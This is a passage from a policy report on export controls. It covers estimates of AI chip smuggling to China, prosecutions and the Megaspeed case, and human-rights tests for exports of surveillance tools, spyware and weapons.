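Their estimate depends mostly on the number of sellers. In July 2024, reporters found about 70 sellers in China openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings. Some listings were probably fake, and some large dealers don't advertise, so Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For example, 70 sellers each selling 170 chips a month would account for about 143,000 chips a year.

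Grunewald and Fist also considered cloud companies that might buy chips in bulk and divert some of them, but estimated only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were also using this route in 2024. That estimate may have been too low, because the largest allegations since then involve bulk purchases. But they warned that they had focused on how smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated its difficulties.

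*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate that runs through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route. At the supply end, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by sales per dealer, much as CNAS had done, and got 700,000.

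The supply-end figure depends heavily on the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. If 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions are real, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch's central assumption was about 25 percent, partly because researchers have found detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud.

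Investigators could use serial numbers to estimate how much chip smuggling they already know about. If they examined 100 smuggled chips in China and traced 25 of them to known cases, those cases would account for roughly a quarter of all smuggled chips. But the 100 chips would have to be a representative sample, and Chinese dealers have no reason to help investigators get one.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, described below, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations. No court has convicted anyone in either case, so Epoch assumed that Megaspeed might have diverted no chips or as many as 50,000.

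| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 772,000 | Number of sellers and sales per seller |
| CNAS figure for 2024 plus ChinaTalk figure for 2025 | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Smuggling in 2025 can be projected from the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Share of smuggling already detected |

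The middle row uses work by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology. The medians are fairly close after accounting for the different periods, but their closeness is weak confirmation because the later estimates draw on the CNAS model. None of the three estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Direct counts are much smaller. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS (2026) puts their total value at about $13.4 million and considers its count almost certainly too low. The researchers could include only shipments whose trade records named the chips, and a careful smuggler would describe the chips as something else.

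### What have prosecutors proved?

The Texas company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. Epoch AI judges that 1,776 H100s from this case probably reached China.

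Cadence also admitted in a plea agreement to violations in its sales to the Chinese military university discussed earlier. American officials believe the university builds supercomputers that support military and nuclear-explosive simulations, according to Fortune (2026). This is the clearest admitted case of American technology reaching a Chinese military institution under another name, although it involved design tools rather than AI chips.

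In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. BIS said the company had illegally shipped $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the usual maximum.

The largest AI chip case had not gone beyond charges when Epoch published its estimate. On March 19, 2026, American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They also charged two of his colleagues. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, describes the allegation that the three sent servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to get past auditors.

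The $2.5 billion figure that news reports often give for this scheme is the value of all the servers sold to an intermediary. Prosecutors alleged that most of those servers went to China, but the only amount they specified was $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. If the allegation about dummy equipment is true, it supports the case for checking each chip's identity electronically.

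In a smaller case from the same month, authorities arrested a Hong Kong citizen and two Americans who had allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and signed false certifications that the equipment was not going to China. A court would have to establish that they knew the certifications were false. The order alone doesn't show that any of the servers reached China.

In a similar case in February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore used the country's own law to charge three men with fraud by false representation. The case involved $390 million worth of servers shipped to Malaysia, and the authorities suspected the men had lied about where the servers would end up, according to Grunewald and Fist. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, but a buyer who lies to a supplier can still commit a crime there.

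| Case | Goods and value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of AI chips, including attempted exports | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| Cadence | Chip-design technology | Plea agreement, July 2025 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million of chipmaking equipment | Civil penalty, February 2026 |
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary | Charges, March 2026 |
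| False certifications | 750 servers worth about $170 million | Charges, March 2026 |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of servers | Charges, February 2025 |

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments announced that they had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The departments also claimed that export control penalties had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports.

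The increase in penalties is a poor measure of the number of violations, because one large settlement can account for most of a year's total. In May 2026 Fortune put the past year's penalties and forfeitures for semiconductor technology going to China at nearly $420 million, and the Applied Materials case made up about 60 percent of that.

American companies and residents also appear often in these cases because American courts can reach them. A buyer who lives in China and never travels to a country that would extradite him is much less likely to face trial. Court records therefore can't show whether American sellers break the rules more or less often than foreign buyers.

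### The conflicting evidence on Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Investigators know its name, its main supplier and the location of many of its servers, but they still have not publicly established whether it diverted any chips.

The main numerical evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, which leaves roughly 50,000 unaccounted for.

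Diversion to China could explain the gap, but so could chips in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, or a difference in how the two counts were made. Confirming that chips are missing from the known sites should be easy, though finding out where they went is much harder. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were elsewhere, an inspector who picked seven serial numbers at random from the sales records would have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

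American critics have pointed to other grounds for suspicion. In October 2025 a letter from Senator Cotton's office summarized a press report about near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia and executives who mostly lived in China. The report also said American officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Boxed chips are odd for a company that makes its money by running them, and they would be easy to ship elsewhere. But construction may have been late, and the chips were still in Malaysia when the officials saw them.

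According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the New York Times alleged that Megaspeed had either made about $2 billion worth of chips available to Chinese companies or reexported them to China. Reexporting the chips without a license would have been illegal, while renting them out from Malaysia was apparently lawful at the time, though BIS now disputes this for some arrangements.

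Outsiders also disagree about Megaspeed's ties to China. Tom's Hardware describes it as the former 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with links to the state. C4ADS traced its ownership and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any. However, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after American investigators asked for its sales records, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). A supplier might do that as a precaution, so the listing isn't an admission that chips went missing.

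It isn't clear who was running the company. In that statement, American officials called Alice Huang the chief executive when they described interviewing her in June 2025. But press reports say she was director and managing director from March to November 2023, and Cotton's letter names James Tan as chief executive. Singapore's police concluded that Huang had given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning.

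#### What Singapore found

Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation in February 2025, four months before the American visit. They suspected several companies of making false declarations when buying servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the equipment had then gone elsewhere.

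In February 2026 the police decided they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offense over the declarations. They returned her passport, and she left that day. The police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people in November, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). None of the six had been in Singapore since the investigation began, which makes them harder to question.

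This result doesn't clear Megaspeed of breaking American law. Singapore's police were investigating whether a particular person had broken Singaporean law by lying, not whether the chips needed an American license. They also had to meet the criminal standard of proof, which is much higher than the standard BIS uses to restrict a buyer.

#### What remains open

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was no evidence that it had exported chips to China. In November 2026 it promised to cooperate with the American government and hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN. The census could resolve much of the dispute if the firm compares serial numbers with Nvidia's records and lets American officials check the results.

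Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), resigned on November 12, 2026, and the company reinstated him on November 23.

Also on November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to sell it American goods, which BIS will probably refuse, according to The Standard's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*. A week earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell had accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reports. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the listing, so it may mainly affect Megaspeed's purchases from other suppliers.

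The Justice Department is still leading a criminal investigation, but it announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang in its November statement. The public evidence gives suppliers good reason to stop selling to the company, though it isn't strong enough to justify counting all 50,000 unaccounted-for chips as diverted.

### Have civilian chips reached China's military?

Chinese military units have openly asked for restricted American chips in their purchasing notices. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Its summary, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reports that more than 540 of them named a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 of those and the H100 in 58.

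The buyers included units responsible for cyber operations and missiles, as well as universities on the Entity List. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the list since 2015, awarded the largest contract, for a cluster worth about $55 million, to the Chinese distributor Digital China.

A tender, or invitation to bid, shows that a buyer wanted a product and was willing to name it. A contract award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it at a certain price. Neither proves that the chips arrived, that they were genuine, or that the buyer used them for the project named in the notice. WireScreen itself found failed tenders and shortages.

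A notice also doesn't show how the chips entered China. Exporters could sell A100s to many Chinese customers before October 2022, so a distributor that supplied one in 2023 might have imported it legally. Even then, BIS restricted sales for Chinese military use, but the original importer might have had no military customer at the time. To prove that someone broke an end-use promise, an investigator would have to trace the chip to a particular sale and find out what the buyer had promised. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia or other American companies knew about the purchases.

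Universities are harder to classify because they do both civilian and military research. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. One state-owned institute awarded a contract for four A100s to run a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted twelve restricted processors to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

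C4ADS was concerned about the maritime university because the university has worked for a ship-design institute owned by a state defense company. That makes military use plausible, but the university could also have wanted the processors for work on containers. A ban on sales to such a university might still be sensible, because the exporter couldn't easily tell the two uses apart after delivery.

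The 56 chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, but they could support smaller military projects, as could the 97 chips that earlier researchers found in military purchasing records. The published records probably omit the most sensitive purchases, which the Chinese military has good reason to keep secret. They also omit some rented computing. WireScreen found that a military logistics force had signed a contract worth about $2.8 million to rent chip time from a commercial Chinese provider. Under such a contract, a civilian company can let the military use its chips without moving them from the building named on its end-use statement.

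John Costello, writing for WireScreen, argues that the controls made buying chips slower and more expensive but didn't stop it. The failed tenders and the frequent use of shell companies support this view. But the records can't show how many chips the military would have bought without the controls, or therefore how much difference the controls made.

### Why nobody knows the violation rate

A violation rate would be the number of broken promises divided by the number of promises made. Both numbers are missing.

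Detected cases are a poor guide to how many end-use promises are broken, because investigators don't choose buyers at random. BIS inspects the shipments that look most suspicious, and journalists look for large sums and famous companies. They may closely scrutinize an honest company with a confusing ownership structure and never notice a careful smuggler who moves 50 chips a year.

The number of promises is also secret. American law generally keeps license applications confidential, and companies don't publish the assurances they get from customers. Many of the chips sold to Southeast Asia before November 2026 didn't need a license because of their destination, so BIS may have no record of what those buyers promised. Sometimes the only written promise was in a private contract with a reseller.

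The answer would also depend on whether the rate counted buyers or chips, since a few smugglers can place very large orders. An official deciding how many companies to inspect might care more about the share of dishonest buyers, while one worried about China's computing power would care more about the share of diverted chips.

The closest figure to a rate is Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. But the world total includes chips that American companies bought for their own US data centers, where the risk of diversion to China is low. The share is probably much higher among chips sold through resellers in Southeast Asia.

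Trade data can't show how often end-use promises are broken, because legal rentals and smuggling both increase imports to the same countries. Grunewald and Fist noted that Nvidia's sales to Singapore had reached 18 percent of its revenue in 2024, even though investors had backed few AI companies in the region, and inferred that a reasonable share of the chips was going to China. But a data center that rents computing power to Chinese customers needs many chips even if there are no local AI companies. The Singapore figure also includes chips that were only billed there.

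Changes in the rules also make it difficult to compare violation rates over time. Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China without a special license until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring one. The department relaxed the restriction that July. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips to China in those few months. Part of any change in the violation rate would therefore come from changes in what the government prohibits rather than in how honest buyers are.

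BIS could get a better estimate by inspecting some buyers at random. If it visited 300 randomly chosen buyers of advanced chips and found no diversion, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all such buyers were diverting chips. That would take about a sixth as many visits as BIS made in fiscal 2025. The inspections would still miss any buyer that could fool an inspector, and they would take time that officers could have spent on more suspicious buyers. Choosing buyers at random would also require a complete list of them, which BIS may not have for chips that passed through several resellers.

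## How are sales of surveillance and military AI judged?

For police equipment, spyware and weapons, exporting governments look at how the buyer treats people as well as the risk of diversion, because a buyer can use the technology against its own critics without diverting it. This is closer to a test of shared values than anything in the chip rules. But the rules often require officials only to consider a buyer's human-rights record, not to refuse the sale because of it.

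### The American human-rights review

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to send "crime control" items, such as fingerprint computers and police-model infrared viewers, to many countries. Under its *Control Policy*, officials generally favor license applications unless there is civil disorder in the country or region, or a risk that the buyer will use the items to violate human rights. BIS doesn't define how large the risk must be or commit to refusing a license when the risk exists.

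Congress set a stricter rule in section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act. It bars licenses to export crime-control equipment to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human-rights violations, unless the President certifies that extraordinary circumstances justify the sale. But the executive branch decides whether such a pattern exists.

In October 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its human rights review to nearly everything else that needs a license, through its *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons*. Officials now consider whether the buyer could use an item specifically to violate human rights. BIS had in mind abuses such as censorship, surveillance, detention and excessive force, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review*.

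The review begins only when an exporter applies for a license. An Emirati government agency can buy AI chips under the July 2026 rule without one, so BIS has no application to review.

Much facial recognition software also ships without an export license. In July 2024, BIS proposed a new control on systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning (Kelley Drye, *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems*, 2024). In the Federal Register, BIS also proposed restricting sales and American support to certain foreign security agencies.

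Neither measure was final on August 25, 2026, when six members of Congress from both parties urged Commerce to act. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), they warned that American companies could still sell facial recognition for domestic surveillance to security agencies in countries such as China, unless those agencies were on the Entity List. They wanted BIS to require licenses for business with all foreign intelligence and security agencies except those in "trusted" countries. To qualify, a country would have to respect human rights, which is a test of values, and not spy on the United States, which is a test of interests.

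### Has American practice changed since 2025?

BIS's human-rights test was still in force in April 2026, but BIS had eased the rules for some goods. In September 2025, it rescinded almost all of a Biden-era rule on firearms exports, according to *BIS Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Export Rule* (Faucette and Wyant, 2025). Klasing and Waltz (2026) argued in *This is Not the Time to Relax the Rules*, an article for Amnesty International, that the change made it easier to arm repressive governments.

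Policy on major weapons changed more clearly. President Biden's 2023 arms-transfer policy ruled out a sale if officials thought the buyer would more likely than not use the weapons for serious violations of international law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a return to his 2018 policy, which requires refusal only if officials know that the buyer will use the weapons for atrocities such as genocide or deliberate attacks on civilians. He had already canceled a 2024 memorandum that required recipients of American weapons to give written assurances that they would obey the laws of war.

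It is harder to tell whether BIS now approves more surveillance equipment for abusive governments, because it keeps individual license decisions confidential.

### The European rule on surveillance tools

European exporters always need a license for the surveillance tools on the EU's control list. These include equipment that intercepts phone calls and intrusion software, which gives an operator secret access to someone's phone or computer. Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation extends controls to unlisted tools, but only to those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" (European Union, 2021).

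An exporter needs a license under Article 5 if its national authority tells it that the items are, or may be, intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and the laws of war. If the exporter discovers such a purpose itself, it must report the sale to the authority, as it would for a weapons program, but the authority can still allow the sale without a license.

The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) treat an exporter as "aware" of a prohibited use only if it has positive knowledge of it. This is narrower than the American standard, under which a high probability can be enough. But the guidelines call for exporters to investigate the buyer and look for red flags, such as reports that someone has misused a similar product, so they can't just avoid asking. The guidelines are not legally binding on exporters,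 as Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch All Controls* notes.

The definition is hard to apply to facial recognition. Suppose a Dutch company sells street cameras to an interior ministry, and a French company sells it software that matches recorded faces with photographs of activists. The guidelines exclude the cameras because they don't collect data from information or telecommunication systems. The software could qualify, but only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, points out that this is hard to establish when the images come from cameras that everyone can see. The complete system might also qualify, but neither company sells it.

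SIPRI found in 2024 that governments and exporters had made little use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters didn't understand when it applied. Companies had asked for worked examples, but the guidelines contain none.

Where figures exist, most European surveillance exports involve older, listed technology. EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products in 2024, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, and 233 of them were for telephone and other telecommunications interception systems. For all dual-use goods that year, the Council of the EU reported €77.6 billion of authorized trade and 487 refusals worth €0.2 billion, or about 0.3 percent of the combined value. Exporters may not apply for sales they expect governments to refuse, so the low rate doesn't prove that reviews are careless.

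Between 2018 and 2023, Bulgaria licensed exports of surveillance technology to countries likely to use it for repression, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026). A license doesn't prove that the buyer received the equipment or misused it, but officials are supposed to judge the risk of misuse before they approve a sale.

Human Rights Watch (2026) also accused the European Commission and EU governments of withholding export data under sweeping exemptions for trade secrets and national security. The Commission replied that so few companies sell these products that even combined figures could reveal confidential business information (Quartz, 2026). The Commission is now evaluating the regulation, including Article 5. The deadline for its public consultation was October 15, 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen utvärderar reglerna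 om produkter med dubbla användningsområden*.

### When must a government refuse to sell weapons?

EU governments judge arms exports by eight criteria, which they adopted in 2008 and revised in 2025. They must refuse a license if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of the laws of war. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same test after it left the EU.

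British ministers can allow some exports even after finding a "clear risk" of misuse. In September 2024, they found a clear risk that Israel might use certain British equipment in serious violations in Gaza, and suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licenses. But they exempted parts for the international F-35 fighter program, because suspending them would have disrupted supplies to other allies. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human-rights organization, challenged the exemption. The High Court rejected the case in June 2025, holding that such a decision belonged to ministers and Parliament.

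The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, has two main tests. Article 6 forbids a sale if the exporting government knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 doesn't forbid the sale, the government must assess the risks under Article 7, including the risk of serious human-rights violations, and consider measures to reduce them. It must refuse the sale if an "overriding risk" remains.

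The treaty doesn't define "overriding." Switzerland interprets it to mean that harm is more likely than not, while New Zealand refuses a sale whenever the risk is substantial. Suppose officials see a 40 percent chance that an interior ministry will use armed drones against protesters. New Zealand would probably refuse the sale, and so would a government that applied the clear-risk test honestly. The treaty would allow it under the Swiss interpretation.

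| Rule | When officials must refuse | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| US human-rights review under the EAR | No fixed threshold | How much risk to accept |
| EU Article 5 | No automatic refusal | Whether to require a license, and whether to grant it |
| EU and UK arms criteria | Clear risk of repression or serious violations | Whether the risk is clear |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Knowledge that the buyer would commit listed crimes | Whether the evidence amounts to knowledge |
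| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | Overriding risk | What "overriding" means |

The treaty doesn't bind the United States or Israel. Both signed it, but neither has ratified it.

### Pegasus and the limits of a promise

Israel's licensing of Pegasus is the best-documented test of end-use promises for surveillance technology. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone, sometimes without the owner clicking on anything. NSO needs permission from Israel's defense ministry for each export, and says it sells only to government agencies to prevent and investigate terrorism and serious crime.

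Researchers found the spyware on other people's phones. *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), by Bill Marczak and John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist whom the UAE later imprisoned. In Mexico, the targets included journalists and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks.

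In July 2021 a group of news organizations reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. The presence of a number on the list doesn't prove that anyone attacked the phone, and NSO disputed the list's connection to its customers.

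Israel's conduct suggests that abuse did not always lead it to stop sales. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon* (2022) that the defense ministry declined to renew Saudi Arabia's license in 2020 because of misuse. The ministry renewed it after the Saudi crown prince called Israel's prime minister. Israel was seeking closer relations with the Gulf states at the time.

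Pressure grew in November 2021, when BIS put NSO on the Entity List. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37. In December it rewrote the declaration that buyers must sign. The new version defines serious crimes as those punishable by at least six years in prison, and specifies that criticizing a government isn't in itself terrorism. It also states that Israel can restrict or disconnect a system that buyers misuse.

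A more precise promise makes a breach easier to recognize, but someone still has to find it. Amnesty found evidence of Pegasus attacks on Indian journalists in 2023 and on two journalists in Serbia in February 2025. India was reportedly on the shortened list of approved countries. These cases show that the tightening didn't end the abuse, but not that officials approved new sales carelessly, because the customers may have bought their systems before 2021.

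NSO can investigate a complaint by demanding a customer's activity logs, and it has said it disconnected ten customers for misuse. But outside researchers discovered most of the publicly known abuses by examining victims' phones.

The largest public penalty came from a lawsuit that WhatsApp filed against NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. A California jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025, but the judge later cut this to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of it, but Israel still licenses the company's exports.

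### American technology in China's police systems

Unlike Pegasus, much of the technology that police use to collect and analyze data on whole populations did not need an export license. In *Silicon Valley Enabled Brutal Mass Detention and Surveillance in China* (2025), Dake Kang and Yael Grauer of the Associated Press used leaked emails, procurement records and marketing material to trace American companies' role in Chinese police systems.

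In 2009 IBM worked with a Chinese defense contractor on the design of a national policing system. In 2019 Dell promoted an AI laptop with "all-race recognition" on its Chinese social media account. Nvidia and Intel worked with Chinese surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras. In Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police software used personal data to flag people as suspicious.

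The companies said they had complied with the law, and IBM said any current misuse of its old systems was outside its control. The documents are strong evidence that companies sought police business, but weaker evidence that a particular American product caused a particular detention, because Chinese companies had often adapted the technology or combined it with their own.

American sanctions have restricted crime-control exports to China since the Tiananmen killings. But an ordinary server or database isn't a crime-control item, even if a police force uses it to rank people by suspicion. BIS put several Chinese surveillance companies on the Entity List in October 2019, after much of this cooperation had taken place.

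### What could Microsoft see?

A cloud company can cut off a customer without waiting for a government. Microsoft did this in September 2025 to a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian's *'A Million Calls an Hour'* (2025) that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They relied on leaked documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. The unit reportedly held about 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, or roughly 200 million hours of audio.

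Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired lawyers to investigate again. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI subscriptions.

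The investigators read Microsoft's own emails, contracts and financial records, but not the ministry's files, which Microsoft treated as private. Microsoft had also said in May that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. Its billing records could show how much data the unit stored and where, but not whether the recordings came from suspected militants or from an entire population. People with inside knowledge had to explain what the storage was for.

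The unit reportedly moved its data out of the Dutch data center within days of the Guardian's report, weeks before Microsoft acted. When Microsoft cut off service, it ended its own part in the program but did not destroy any recordings. American export rules would not have prevented the arrangement. The later November 2026 rule on remote access covers companies from China and other D:5 countries, but not companies from Israel.

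### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

No arms control treaty in force specifically governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Exporters instead classify these weapons by their other features. An armed drone can count as a combat aircraft under the Arms Trade Treaty, whether a pilot or a computer chooses its targets.

In the 1990s, Israel sold China the Harpy, an autonomous drone that circles an area, searches for radar signals and dives into their source. When Israel prepared to service or upgrade the drones in 2004, the United States objected, mainly because they could threaten American and Taiwanese forces rather than because they were autonomous. The dispute led Israel to write the 2007 export law under which it now licenses the Pegasus spyware.

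The US Munitions List, which identifies the weapons that the State Department licenses, covers some autonomous functions. It includes flight controls that let drones fly as a swarm and, if armed, coordinate their targeting. It also includes fire-control systems, which aim weapons, and software directly related to those systems. The Arms Trade Treaty covers weapons, ammunition and some parts, but has no category for software.

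General-purpose software is harder to classify. A program that finds vehicles in satellite images could help a relief agency count trucks or an air force choose targets. If its developer designed it for commercial customers, it may fall outside the munitions list, and BIS may require a license only for certain military buyers. An army could then build a targeting system from a commercial image model, a database and rented computing power without importing anything its suppliers regard as a weapon.

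The United States has made it easier to export drones. In September 2025 it announced that it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft, instead of starting with a strong presumption of denial. In January 2026 BIS relaxed controls on some commercial drones for allies and partners but kept stricter limits on higher-performance models, according to Fenwick's *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones* (2026).

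More than 50 governments have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They pledge to test their military AI, train its users and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no export provisions, so it doesn't change export rules. An exporting country could make similar safeguards a condition of a license, but it can also sell to a government that hasn't endorsed the declaration.

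### Do exporters apply the tests selectively?

Critics charge that exporting governments enforce human rights standards against rivals but not against friends. The Saudi Pegasus license and the British F-35 exemption support this charge, because in both cases the government had recognized misuse or a clear risk of it and then put another interest first. BIS also gave Emirati agencies license-free access to advanced chips ten years after researchers exposed the attempt to spy on Mansoor.

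The American record on listing companies is more mixed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions May Be Imposed for Human Rights Violations* describes one group of additions to the Entity List from China, Burma, Russia and Nicaragua, none of which is an American partner. But BIS has also listed companies from friendly countries, including NSO and the Canadian company Sandvine, whose technology Egypt had used to monitor and censor the web. BIS removed Sandvine in October 2024 after the company changed its business and promised to leave dozens of countries.

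Governments have good reason to keep some discretion. The same interception system can help police find a kidnapper or a dissident, and a country with a brutal secret police may have an honest forensic laboratory. A rule based only on a country's human-rights rating would treat the laboratory and the secret police alike. Officials may also know things about a buyer that they can't publish. And a supplier that stays involved can sometimes demand logs or disconnect a system, while a buyer it turns away may go to a seller that sets no conditions.

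These arguments justify treating buyers differently, but they don't justify keeping the decisions secret. To test for selectivity, researchers would compare applications for the same product from the exporter's partners and from other governments with similar records of abuse. EU governments could make this possible by publishing each application's destination, product type and outcome after two or three years. The delay would reduce the harm to companies, though it might not satisfy a government that wants its purchases to stay secret.

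Openness also affects who can challenge a decision. Al-Haq lost its case over the F-35 parts, but it could argue in detail because British ministers had announced the risk they found and their reason for making an exception. When Amnesty supporters asked a Tel Aviv court to revoke NSO's export license in 2020, the court heard the case behind closed doors and dismissed it for lack of evidence.

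## How do allied governments coordinate their controls?

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get a good substitute from another country. In 2020 BIS began requiring the American company Applied Materials to get a license before it sold certain chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. People at Applied Materials worried that SMIC would turn to competitors, according to internal messages described in Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. If a competitor such as Tokyo Electron of Japan had filled the order, SMIC would still have had its machines, and the United States would have lost a sale without gaining any security.

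Governments can face this problem even when they agree about the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and Japanese companies each sell China $2 billion worth of similar tools a year. Each government values keeping the tools out of China at $3 billion a year, but gets this benefit only if both countries stop selling. The table shows what each country gains or loses compared with when both sell.

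| | Japan restricts | Japan sells |
|---|---|---|
| **US restricts** | Each gains $1 billion | US loses $2 billion, Japan gains $2 billion |
| **US sells** | US gains $2 billion, Japan loses $2 billion | No change |

The United States and Japan are both better off if both restrict exports. But each has an incentive to sell, regardless of what the other does. If Japan sells, its companies keep their own orders, and they also take over American ones if the United States restricts.

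Japan would keep its export controls if it valued the security benefit at more than $4 billion, or if the United States threatened a penalty of more than $1 billion for selling. An outsider would see the same result either way, so it would be hard to tell whether an ally restricts its exports because it agrees or because it has to.

The United States has even less control over lithography, because no American company makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates that market, so an American ban depends on Dutch cooperation or on American power over ASML.

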